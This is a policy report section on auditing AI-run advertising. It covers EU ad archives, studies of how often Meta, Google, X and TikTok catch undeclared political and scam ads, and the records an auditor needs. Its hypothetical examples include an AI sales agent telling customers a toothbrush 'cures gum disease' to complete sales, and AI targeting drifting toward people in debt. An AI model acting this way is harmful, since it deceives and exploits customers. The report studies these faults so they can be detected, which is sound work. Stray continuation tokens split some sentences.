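The largest recent comparison, Meyer's *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (2025), covers the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Meyer worked with research teams that collected party ads from 15 countries for the two months before the vote. They found 29,989 ads costing about €8.7 million. Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, had spent €851,000, about a tenth of the total. Outsiders could not have produced these figures without archives.

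Meyer also checked some of the entries against 19 requirements in the political advertising regulation, which did not yet apply. The teams could not test three of the requirements, partly because the archives don't link to the original ads.

| Requirement | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 9 | 7 |
| Partly met | 4 | 5 |
| Not met | 3 | 4 |
| Not tested | 3 | 3 |

Neither company explained how it used AI to target or deliver the ads, a gap that would matter most in an AI-run campaign.

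The search tools also caused problems. Google's archive allowed searches by advertiser and date but not by keyword. It offered a bulk download, but the teams had to do a lot of cleaning before they could use the data. Meta's archive allowed keyword searches but showed only active ads by default, and it sometimes switched between American and European date formats. Its API returned fewer ads than the website and could not look up an ad by its number. A researcher who relied on only one way of searching would have undercounted the ads without knowing it.

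The teams did their first analysis in April and May 2025, but by August Meta's library no longer showed which audiences the parties had chosen. For Ireland, the researchers had to use figures on who had seen the ads instead. These made Irish parties appear to target men and women separately, though Meyer suspects they had selected everyone. An archive therefore needs to show both the audience an advertiser chose and the audience that saw the ad, because the difference between them is the best public clue to what the delivery system did.

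The worst-documented archive belonged to X. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned its ad repository. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that some of the information in the repository was wrong. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* describes a search tool that checked for updates exactly 100 times, at two seconds each, before delivering any report, even an empty one. At that speed, 1,000 reports requested one after another would take about 56 hours.

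The bigger problem with X's repository was missing ads. A French research institute checked it for ads that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them. The Commission's own research supported the finding. The other ads were probably missing because the repository could not retrieve ads from suspended or deleted accounts. Those accounts probably include a high share of scammers, so even a random sample from the repository would understate the share of scam ads on X. Detecting such a gap requires an outside record, such as ads saved by volunteers.

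X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out a plan for faster and better search, fuller information and an API. The Commission accepted the plan in July even though the board of national regulators had called it insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

TikTok avoided a fine by making binding promises on the day X was penalized. TikTok will show each ad in full as it appears in users' feeds, update its archive within 24 hours, and publish the advertiser's targeting criteria along with totals by gender, age group and country, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The deadlines for these changes range from two to 12 months. The 24-hour limit is especially useful for auditing AI-run campaigns because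 their ad variants change quickly.

Better archives would still not settle the larger question of whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks*, a study the Commission published in October 2026, concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to make this clear.

### When the platform searches its own archive

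An archive can also mislead if its owner knows what outsiders will look for. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam ads in Japan (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the company's ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams from the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort.

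Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the company had meant to mislead anyone. He told Reuters that staff check the ad library because fewer scam ads there means fewer on the platform, according to Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators' view according to Reuters*. He also pointed to a 50% fall in scams reported by users.

The searches stopped being a fair measure once Meta had cleaned up their results, although Stone is right that every deletion removed a real scam. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the popular searches find 2,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 2,000, a regulator who repeats the searches sees a fall of 100%, while the true fall is 20%. An auditor can reduce this problem by changing the search terms, keeping them private, and drawing random samples through bulk access.

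### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both cited legal uncertainty under the new regulation but emphasised different problems. Google objected to the definition of political advertising, which covers messages meant to influence laws as well as elections. Its own definition of election ads had included only ads about parties, national and EU politicians, and certain referendums, and it argued that it could not reliably identify ads in the much wider category.

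Meta's definition of political ads already included social issues, so the new definition was a smaller change for it. It objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery, which it said would make ads less relevant. It also said it had no guarantee that regulators would accept a redesigned product. Its last political ads in the EU ran in early October 2025.

Advertisers' targeting choices were simple, so the targeting objection seems to concern Meta's delivery system. According to Meyer, both platforms already limited political advertisers in the EU to choosing location, age and gender, and most parties targeted broadly. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), by a researcher who has analysed more than 113 elections worldwide, reports that the median share of an election budget spent on ads with three or more targeting criteria was about 7%. But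 Meta's system decided who within the chosen audience saw each ad, and Who Targets Me thinks Meta could not guarantee that the system never used the sensitive data that the regulation rules out.

The critics' main reply is that under a ban, a platform still has to recognise political ads to reject them, just as it had to recognise them to label them. The ads that get through now have no verified sponsor and no entry in a political archive. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Irish politicians' ads were still appearing on Meta in September 2026, and that Meta rejected them when someone pointed them out. In Germany, Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) counted a few hundred ads mentioning three large parties, though they reached few people and hardly any came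 from official campaigns. So the ban has removed most open party advertising, leaving the ads that an archive of declared ads was worst at recording.

The critics also expect the ban to hurt the wrong groups. Charities lose a way to find donors, and candidates who are unknown or dull lose a way to reach their district. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms in the three months before Germany's 2025 election, so its rivals gave up much more. This doesn't show the AfD gained votes from the ban, since research generally finds that political ads have small effects.

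Google also deleted its archive of EU political ads, which covered seven years. Anyone who wants to check Meyer's figure of €3.4 million for party spending on Google now needs a copy that someone saved beforehand. The deletion followed a law meant to preserve political ads for seven years, which suggests that a public archive shouldn't depend on a company staying in the market.

Replacements have been poor so far. In the Dutch election of October 2025, advertisers reported their own campaigns on a site run by media trade associations. They named the channels they had used for only 43 of the 65 campaigns that AlgoSoc tracked, and the three largest campaigns without this information were worth more than €3.2 million. In Hungary's 2026 election, researchers could still find 183 ads by one pro-government group in Meta's library. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?* reports that they couldn't tell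 whether any political ads had run on YouTube, because Google's archive listed no breaches of its ban. There may have been no such ads, or Google may not have recorded them.

### One ad with thousands of versions

All these archives are organized around individual ads, and an AI-run campaign has no obvious equivalent unit. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over scam ads on Meta, quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing tools that can produce "like, 4,000 different versions" of one ad. According to the complaint, a Reuters reporter who tried the tools decided not to post the results because they were more misleading than his drafts. These are one side's allegations in a court case, but they show why examining a single version of an ad isn't enough.

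Meta's ad library can group several versions of an ad under one entry, with one spending range and one impressions range for all of them. When an ad takes its products from a catalogue, the entry may show an unfilled template.

One of the main reasons for having public archives of political ads is to expose contradictory promises, but an archive can fail to do this if it shows too few versions of an ad or doesn't give impressions for each version. For example, a party might let an AI-run campaign promote its transport policy with 4,000 versions of an ad. Forty tell pensioners that buses will be free, which the party has not promised, and another 40 tell drivers that it will build no bus lanes. Because these 80 versions do well, they receive half of all impressions. If the archive shows only one version, about "better buses", it hides both promises. If it shows all 4,000 but gives only a total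 for impressions, a reader would think that the 80 versions were a tiny part of the campaign.

EU law doesn't yet settle how much an archive must store. The Digital Services Act requires "the content of the advertisement", without mentioning generated versions. TikTok's promise to show ads as they appear in users' feeds could be read as covering every version, but it isn't explicit. For the European repository, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) requires information that identifies the ad, and a permanent link only "where available". This information could be the ad's full text or just a number the publisher assigned. The rules also provide for version tags, but these track corrections to an entry, not variants of an ad.

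The Commission collected evidence until 2 December 2026 for guidelines on the Digital Services Act archives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The guidelines could be more specific and require an archive to list every version of an ad shown to more than a certain number of people, with the number of impressions for each.

### Showing who received which version

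Archives cannot publish recipients' names, and even totals can expose people when few people see a version. If 500 Germans see one version and the archive divides them by six age groups, two genders and 16 states, the 192 resulting groups average fewer than three people each. Someone who knows that a neighbour was in the campaign's audience might work out which version she saw, and from that what the system had inferred about her.

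The usual way to protect recipients' privacy is to publish only the versions of a message that a minimum number of people saw. A minimum of 100 would work for the transport campaign if most of its versions had thousands of viewers. But if a campaign sent each person a different message, no version would qualify and the archive would be empty. Even with names removed, a message that mentions a cancelled operation at a small local hospital may identify its recipient.

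A breakdown by age, gender and place also won't reveal harms such as the lender's drift towards people in debt. A public archive could add broad totals for the signals the system used, such as "visited a debt advice site", but each extra category makes the groups smaller. An independent body would have to analyse the records in private to find this kind of harm, as it could with data on ethnicity.

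### Email, text messages and chat

The EU's definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", so it can include an email or a text. But the duty to submit notices to the European repository falls on publishers, meaning businesses that carry political advertising as a service. A party that writes emails with its own software and sends them to its own list may not count as a publisher. The regulation's targeting rules also exempt newsletters to members and subscribers unless the party uses personal data to further select recipients or messages, so a party whose AI tailors each newsletter would probably lose the exemption. Paid posts by influencers also fall outside the repository, according to Liberties, a European civil rights group.

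Outsiders have built partial archives themselves. In 2012 the news organisation ProPublica asked readers to forward emails from the US presidential campaigns and describe themselves, then compared the versions that different people had received. For the 2020 US elections, researchers led by Arunesh Mathur signed up to mailing lists and collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations. Because they used invented addresses, they can publish every email without exposing a real recipient. But an invented subscriber has no history of donations or web visits, so an AI-run campaign may send it the blandest version of a message.

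Canada's rule on voter calls comes closer to creating an official record. Organisations that use calling companies or automated calls to contact voters during a federal election must register with the telecoms regulator, and callers must keep the scripts and recordings for three years. Investigators can ask for these, but the public can't browse them. The rule suits calls that repeat one script, but a similar rule for an AI that writes each text message would have to cover the finished messages as well as the AI's instructions. American mobile networks already ask businesses to submit sample messages before sending automated texts, but the sender picks the samples in advance, so they reveal little about what an AI will write later.

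A public archive of real chats would be the most intrusive, because customers reveal their circumstances in them. An archive could instead hold test conversations, in which auditors play customers and ask a fixed set of questions each week. This would let outsiders see whether the agent's promises change without exposing anyone's private information. The agent may behave differently with real customers, so test conversations can't show how common a fault is.

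### Three designs for an archive

Deciding who may see the material is harder than storing all of it. Two million emails of 2,000 characters each take up about four gigabytes, which fits on a phone, though video would take up far more.

| Design | What it would let outsiders check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every message | Any claim, including rare ones | Exposes recipients of personal messages |
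| Publish templates and a random sample | Fixed wording and common faults | Misses rare faults and small groups |
| Give the full record to approved researchers | Rare faults and who received what | Few people can look, and approval takes time |

Full publication makes sense for ads that many people saw, because it would let journalists and rival parties search for contradictory promises, as archives already do for ordinary political ads. For messages written to one person, it is safer to publish the templates and a random sample of messages, provided someone removes the personal details first. Readers could use the sample to estimate how often the messages make a false promise, but it could easily miss a false promise that only a few hundred people received, like the toothbrush agent's claim about gum disease. Publishing only the templates would be worse, since the AI may add a false promise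 when it fills in the blanks.

Approved researchers could look for such promises in the full record and compare the recipients with everyone else. They would depend on the platform's cooperation. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that €40 million of X's fine was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Journalists and opposing candidates, who have the strongest reasons to look during an election, might not qualify for access.

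The best arrangement is probably to publish every message that reaches a minimum audience, publish a random sample of the rest, and give approved researchers the complete record. Someone other than the advertiser or the platform should draw the sample from all the messages sent, including those since deleted. Otherwise a company could clean up the sample before publishing it, much as Meta's staff cleaned up the search results in Japan.

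## How much does review after publication catch?

Review after publication has caught only a small share of undeclared political ads. The two largest studies of Meta put the share between 5% and 22%, depending on which ads they count. Nearly all field measurements concern whether an ad was political. A few concern fraud, and none measures how often reviewers find harmful targeting.

Review after publication can fail in four ways. The platform may miss an ad's violation or detect it too late. It may remove the ad but let the advertiser run another. Or it may do little until someone outside the company presses it to act.

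### Violations that the platform does not detect

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) covers 33.8 million ads collected from 215,030 Facebook pages between July 2020 and February 2021. At the time, when Facebook found an undeclared political ad running, it took the ad down and marked it in its archive. The researchers' software copied each page's active ads about once a day. Two weeks after an ad first appeared, the software checked whether Facebook had marked it.

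To measure false alarms, three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had marked as political in the US, and agreed that 55% were not. To measure misses, the researchers relied on a Facebook rule that candidates, parties and other political figures must declare every ad. They counted an ad from one of those advertisers' pages as a miss if the buyer had not declared it and Facebook had not marked it.

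| | Facebook marked it within 14 days | Facebook did not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | About 40,191 | Not counted |

These counts give a recall of 22% and a precision of 45%. The false alarms included many ads for ordinary products and one for a shop called Mayors.

Both figures probably overstate Facebook's performance. The three readers could not agree on 23% of the marked ads, and the table counts those as correct detections. Without them, precision falls to 22% and recall to 12%. The table also compares correct detections from all advertisers with misses from obviously political pages only. On those political pages, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%.

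The study excludes ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the 2020 election because the buyers had not completed its authorisation process. Review after publication therefore dealt only with ads that had passed an earlier check, and some may have been harder to recognise. But a simple rule could have caught many of the misses, because they came from pages that described themselves as belonging to a politician or a political organisation.

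When American political pages failed to declare an ad, Facebook caught it only 3.7% of the time. Less than 1% of all ads from these pages escaped both declaration and detection, compared with 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, but the US figure was low because American advertisers declared nearly all their ads. An auditor who includes properly declared ads in the total will overestimate how well the review works.

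*Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) found similar problems in 16 EU countries. Because the Digital Services Act required Meta to provide data on all ads aimed at EU countries, the researchers did not have to start from a list of known political pages. They estimated that Meta moderated 7.7% of undeclared political ads, and that over 60% of the ads it moderated as political fell outside its own definition. At those rates, for every 100 undeclared political ads, Meta would catch about eight and wrongly act against about a dozen ads that did not meet its definition.

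A reviewer who flags more ads usually misses fewer political ones but raises more false alarms. Meta had high rates of both errors, so flagging more or fewer ads would not alone have solved the problem. It needed better information, such as who was advertising, or a clearer definition of a political ad.

Meta also missed many political ads after its EU ban took effect in October 2025. According to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*, the Hungarian research institute Political Capital examined 181 ads that 14 candidates of the governing party, Fidesz, ran in January 2026. Meta classified 19 of them, about 10%, as political and removed them. The others avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events or the candidate's personal image. Meta also rejected every ad that the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf submitted immediately after the ban. Faktograf later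 changed its approach and got some campaigns approved.

### Detection that comes too late

When Facebook caught an ad in 2020 and 2021, it usually did so quickly. Le Pochat and colleagues found that half the ads it marked within 14 days had run for less than two days. But half of political ads finished in under three days anyway.

Another 49,263 ads stopped running within two weeks, and Facebook marked them only afterward. Together with the 5,885 ads that ran for more than a week before Facebook caught them, they make up about 45% of all detections, which came too late to prevent much exposure. A late mark still has some value, because it puts the ad in the public archive and on the advertiser's record.

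The ads that Facebook marked within 14 days had already received between 2.1 and 2.4 billion impressions. More than half of those ads were probably not political, so the ads that broke the rules may have received closer to one billion. The researchers estimated that the ads Facebook missed on political pages received another 2.2 to 2.4 billion impressions.

A review's protection depends on both its recall and its speed. If all the bad ads are about the same size, then:

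share of bad impressions prevented = recall × share of an ad's impressions still to come when the platform removes it

Suppose a review catches 22% of bad ads, each ad would run for three days, and caught ads are removed two days after publication. If impressions are spread evenly, the review prevents 22% × ⅓, or about 7%, of the bad impressions. Doubling the share of bad ads caught would raise this to about 15%. Keeping that share at 22% but removing the ads after half a day would raise it to about 18%.

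Ads can reach much of a country within a few days. On 30 March 2026, less than two weeks before Hungary's parliamentary election, someone created a Facebook profile named Spingler Károly with a photograph of a Russian businessman. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (Liberties, 2026) cites the fact-checking site Lakmusz's finding that the profile quickly launched at least 34 ads for about €5,000. Meta removed many of them, but at least 6.8 million users had already seen them. That total may count some people more than once, since Hungary has fewer than ten million inhabitants.

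### Removed ads that come back

Removing an ad achieves little if the advertiser can replace it the next morning. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues followed four Facebook pages that advertised AI-generated videos in one Hungarian constituency of about 76,000 registered voters before the 2026 election. Nobody could establish who ran the pages. Together, the pages placed 662 ads, and Meta eventually classified most of them as political.

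One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), ran 121 ads for five cartoon-style videos. The videos promoted the small Two-Tailed Dog Party and attacked Tisza, the main opposition party, probably to split the opposition vote. The Two-Tailed Dog Party denied any connection to the page. Meta classified all 121 ads as political and repeatedly stopped individual ones, but the page still had at least one ad running every day for 50 days.

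The page kept advertising by running several ads for the same video at once, up to 17, and launching more as they ended. In 111 of 116 cases, a new ad for the same video appeared by the day after the previous one ended. These cases may not all have been evasions, because Meta's archive doesn't always show whether Meta removed an ad or the ad reached its end date. The page's most widely seen ad reached 158,687 accounts, about twice the number of registered voters in the constituency, though some accounts probably belonged to people who lived elsewhere or were too young to vote.

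Meta's removals are easier to count for another of the pages, Nem a mi háborúnk ("Not Our War"), which showed realistic scenes of Hungarians dying in a war.

| Month in 2026 | Ads launched | Ads removed by Meta | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| February | 233 | 175 | 75% |
| March | 76 | 65 | 86% |

Removing 86% of a page's ads still left the operators able to continue elsewhere. By 28 February, Meta had removed ten ads for a video about a soldier and his widow. That same day, the video reappeared in an ad on a page created the day before. The new ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts.

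Meta also treated copies of the same video differently. On 6 February, the first page launched ten ads for another war video. Meta removed five within four days for violence, but left the other five running until 23 February. The operators then replaced the opening scene, in which a helicopter is shot down, with an ultrasound scan of an unborn child. When Meta began removing the video for being political rather than violent, the operators went back to the original version.

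The pages may have had little effect on the result, since Tisza's candidate won the constituency. Four pages in one constituency are also too few to show how common such operations were. But another group, the pro-government Nemzeti Ellenállás Mozgalom, used a similar method more widely. Liberties reported that the group resubmitted removed ads with small changes, and that Meta eventually classified 84% of the group's 183 ads as political, often after many people had seen them. Political Capital estimated that the group spent at least €200,000.

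Le Pochat and colleagues had found the same weakness five years earlier. The 75 pages with the most marked ads all continued advertising after Facebook caught them. Only 3.3% of pages with a marked ad later disappeared from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study, so getting caught didn't seem to put a page at much risk. When Facebook temporarily banned political ads after the 2020 US election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

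Software could easily have recognised the Hungarian copies, because many of them were identical files. An AI-run campaign is harder to recognise because it can express the same false claim in new words and pictures each time, so blocking one ad number, or even one video file, would not stop it.

### Scam ads that Meta suspected

The best figures on fraudulent ads come from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud each day. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta also projected that ads for scams and banned goods together would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

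Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. According to The Media Leader, a Meta representative later said that "real scams" might have accounted for 3–4% of the company's 2024 revenue, which the publication calculated to be $5 billion to $7 billion.

Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Neither figure measures the share of scams Meta caught. The 134 million pieces of removed content can't be compared with the 15 billion, which counts impressions. User reports are a weak measure if people stop bothering to file them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers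 sending messages.

Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's systems had already flagged. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software accurately gave 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance each, about 800 of them would be frauds, and the rule would ban none. Meta instead charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more in its ad auctions. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly.

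The rules on repeat offenders were also lenient. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Human review sometimes let scam ads run longer. When software flagged an ad bought through one of Meta's large Chinese agency partners, Meta left it running until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to gain "massive impressions". In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the system by using agencies with access to these protected accounts to buy ads that offered a 10% weekly return. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people.

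Better detection would not have removed every scam either, because some fell outside Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and improbable discounts on designer goods. An audit that only checks messages against a list of rules will also miss faults the list doesn't cover, unless someone updates it.

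### Removals after outside pressure

Cyprus held a parliamentary election on 24 May 2026. Researchers at MedDMO, a group that studies online media in the Mediterranean, searched the ad archives of Meta, TikTok and Google for the names of parties and of all 753 candidates, beginning in October 2025. All three companies had banned political ads in the EU. The table gives the results reported in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026).

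| | Meta | TikTok | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned political ads found | At least 2,457 | 887 | 15 |
| Advertisers | Not reported | 67 | 1 |
| Removals before pressure from researchers | Under 1% of ads removed while active | 1 in 220 days | Not reported |
| Removals after a meeting with researchers | 687 notices in 30 hours | 631 in five days | Not reported |

Before the meeting, Meta had never issued more than four takedown notices in a day. TikTok had removed only one ad by 16 May, eight days before the vote. By the time it removed the other 631, many had probably already had their effect.

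The meetings may not explain every removal, since the platforms might have planned to remove some of these ads anyway as the election approached. But it is unlikely that both companies happened to start large clean-ups just after meeting the same researchers. MedDMO also reports in *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* that direct contact with the platforms and the European Commission brought much faster responses than the standard reporting channels.

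The search took two people only about a month each. They started with an official list of candidates that Meta and TikTok could have used themselves. Many of the ads on Meta came from candidates' own accounts. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

In Hungary, Meta removed 73% of the 1,739 items that Political Capital reported to it, and 61% of the ads among them. It usually responded within a day, and within an hour or two on election day. The 61% covers only ads that the researchers found, so it doesn't measure recall, but it suggests that Meta could enforce its rules much more often when someone else found the ads. Google did not reply to Political Capital's reports of 15 ads and removed none of them, although Meta had removed nearly identical ones.

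Liberties notes that Hungary had no working authority to enforce the EU's political advertising rules during the campaign. People who bought undeclared ads therefore faced little risk of a penalty.

Pressure can also come from inside a company, which can later withdraw it. According to the documents Reuters saw, a special Meta team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

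In early 2025, a separate team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to another document. Stone said this was not a hard limit. If the limit did constrain the team, better detection would have helped only until the lost revenue reached that amount.

### Checking the ad or checking the advertiser

A platform that checks each ad separately has to make the same decision thousands of times, and an advertiser can keep trying until it gets the decision it wants. If the platform instead verifies who advertisers are before accepting their ads, it can apply stricter rules to candidates and has a better chance of keeping out people it has banned.

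MedDMO's researchers concluded that Google's identity checks had greatly limited the entry of political advertisers in Cyprus. The low count of 15 ads supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because Cypriot politicians may have had less interest in advertising on Google, and Google's archive is harder to search.

The evidence from Taiwan is stronger because Meta could compare results before and after verification became compulsory. Carrier Management reports that about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan had broken its rules on false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it.

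Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in ads that impersonate someone. Those figures cover particular kinds of scam and reflect more than verification, because Taiwan also scans Meta's ads with its own AI system, runs a public reporting portal and can fine platforms. The 29% is therefore a better guide to what verification can do alone, at least at first.

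When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that the company would mostly be relocating the scams unless it verified advertisers everywhere. They estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside other tools.

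Meta (2026) has since announced, in March, that it aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. But the target measures revenue, and even a small share of Meta's revenue could include many fraudulent ads. If the company's rough estimate for 2024 was right, scams and banned goods brought in about a tenth of its revenue that year, roughly the share the target leaves to unverified advertisers.

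Fraudsters can also get past verification by using AI to forge identity documents, or by renting an account that someone else has verified. In Cyprus, MedDMO found five anonymous operations that together ran more than 450 political ads. *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes how some of them replaced their accounts after a platform acted against them.

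Knowing who the advertiser is also doesn't help if the platform doesn't act on it. The Cypriot candidates who used their official accounts advertised openly. A rule against candidates buying ads would have stopped them, but Meta asked buyers whether their ad was political and did not check whether they were candidates. Verification also can't catch an honest company whose AI writes exaggerated claims.

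### How much carries over to a firm's own campaign?

A firm auditing its own campaign has large advantages over Meta. It knows who the sender is, can keep a full log of messages and recipients, and can draw a random sample from that log. It can also write clear rules. The toothbrush company can decide exactly which comparison must accompany "twice as much plaque", whereas Le Pochat and colleagues' readers struggled to agree on what was political. The recall of 5% to 22% therefore poorly predicts what the firm would catch. The 45% recall in Amazon's test of its own ads is a closer comparison, though few of the rejected texts were deceptive.

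Delay causes almost the same problem in marketing. If the toothbrush company reviews new headlines every Friday, a false one launched on Monday runs for four days before anyone checks it, and a system that favors clicks may have given it most of the impressions by then. The problem is worse with email. The company can stop an ad halfway through its run, but once it has sent an email to 200,000 people, a review can only prevent similar mistakes in later emails.

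The firm can stop its own system from repeating a claim more easily than Meta can stop an outside advertiser, but only if it corrects the source of the claim. If an auditor deletes the headline "Removes all plaque" but leaves the claim in the product description, the system may write "Leaves no plaque behind" the same afternoon, much as Kutyakalandok replaced its ads. The auditor needs to correct the description, search for other variants that make the claim, and check again after the next batch.

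A firm with a full log may still fail to act on it. Meta had detailed records of its advertisers and internal estimates of the harm, yet the documents describe limits on how much revenue its enforcement could cost. A marketing manager whose bonus depends on sales has a similar reason to leave a successful headline running while someone looks into it. The firm can reduce this conflict by letting the auditor pause a variant without the manager's permission.

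These studies are least useful for detecting harmful targeting. The Cypriot and Hungarian researchers could identify a political ad from its words, pictures or sponsor. They could not have found that way that the lender's targeting had drifted towards people in debt, because nothing in the ad itself was wrong. Even a review that removed every false or undeclared ad on the day it appeared could miss the lender's ad.

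## What records and access does a trustworthy audit need?

An auditor can discover that the lender's loan offer is increasingly going to people in debt only if the lender has recorded who received it and why the system chose them. A firm has to record these details when it sends each message, because it usually can't reconstruct them later.

### What to record about each message

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
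|---|---|
| Final text and images, as delivered | Whether the message broke a rule |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the product information | When a fault began and what probably caused it |
| Facts the system used or inferred about the recipient | Whether the targeting or tailoring was harmful |
| The goal the system was pursuing | Whether the fault helped the system reach its goal |
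| Review scores, and the threshold for blocking | Why the review let the message through |
| Delivery time and a code for the recipient | Who else received the same claim, and when |
| Outcome, such as a purchase, return or complaint | Who may have lost money |

A firm that keeps only the instructions can't reliably reproduce a message later, because a language model can write a different message each time and the supplier may have retired the model by then.

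Records of paid ads are split between the advertiser, which has the text it approved, and the platform, which has data on which version ran and who saw it. The advertiser should therefore agree with the platform on which records it will provide before the campaign starts, in line with the ICO's advice to get evidence from suppliers.

### One complaint, with and without the records

In November, a customer tells the toothbrush company that in August its chat agent promised the brush would cure her bleeding gums, but she has no screenshot of the chat. She put off seeing a dentist, and her gums got worse.

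Suppose the company has kept only its current instructions and weekly sales totals. An employee asks the agent about bleeding gums 50 times and gets 50 accurate answers. But the company has changed the instructions twice since August, so the test can't show what the agent told the customer in August. The company refunds her as a goodwill gesture and closes the case.

With full records, the employee finds the conversation in a few minutes. The agent did write that the brush "cures gum disease". It was using version 14 of its product information, it had noted that the customer had bleeding gums, and its goal was completed sales. The automated review gave the reply a risk score of 0.35, but the company blocked only replies that scored above 0.5, and the customer bought the brush 11 minutes later.

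The employee then compares version 14 with version 13 and sees that someone added a customer review containing the words "cured my gum disease". The employee searches for similar claims and finds that they went to 2,000 customers, all of whom had mentioned gum trouble. The company can now correct the product information, lower the blocking threshold for health claims and contact the other 1,999. To confirm that the review caused the fault, the company would have to run the old agent with and without the review, which is possible only if the old model is still available.

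### Privacy and the right to deletion

The same log also identifies people with bleeding gums. EU data protection law lets a firm keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. People can also ask a firm to delete their data, though the firm may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. A firm therefore can't keep every conversation forever just because an auditor might want it.

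Recording less detail helps protect customers' privacy. To check the targeting, an auditor may need to know that the system tagged a customer with "gum trouble", but not everything she wrote about her health. The firm can also replace names with codes and store the list linking the two separately, under the control of someone outside the marketing team.

A short retention period limits the damage from a leak, but many complaints arrive late. If the company had deleted its August conversations after 60 days, they would have been gone by the time the complaint arrived in November.

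The company could instead delete most conversations after 60 days and keep a random 1% for longer. Out of 10 million messages, it would keep 100,000, including about 20 of the 2,000 false promises, enough to show that the fault existed and roughly how common it was. But it would probably no longer have the complaining customer's conversation, and it couldn't identify most of the other customers who received false promises. It should suspend deletion of related messages as soon as a complaint or an audit reveals a serious fault.

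An auditor can use hashes to check whether a company has altered the records it kept. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing a single letter produces a different code. The company calculates a hash for each message and sends the hashes to the auditor every night. If the company later shows the auditor a message, the auditor recalculates its hash and checks that it matches the one the company sent.

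The company can delete a customer's message and keep its hash. But someone could guess a short message, hash it and check for a match, so the company should add a random number to each message before hashing it, and delete that number along with the message. Hashes also can't show that a record was true or complete when the company made it. A dishonest company could delete its worst messages and claim that customers had asked it to, so the auditor should compare the number of deletions with the number of requests.

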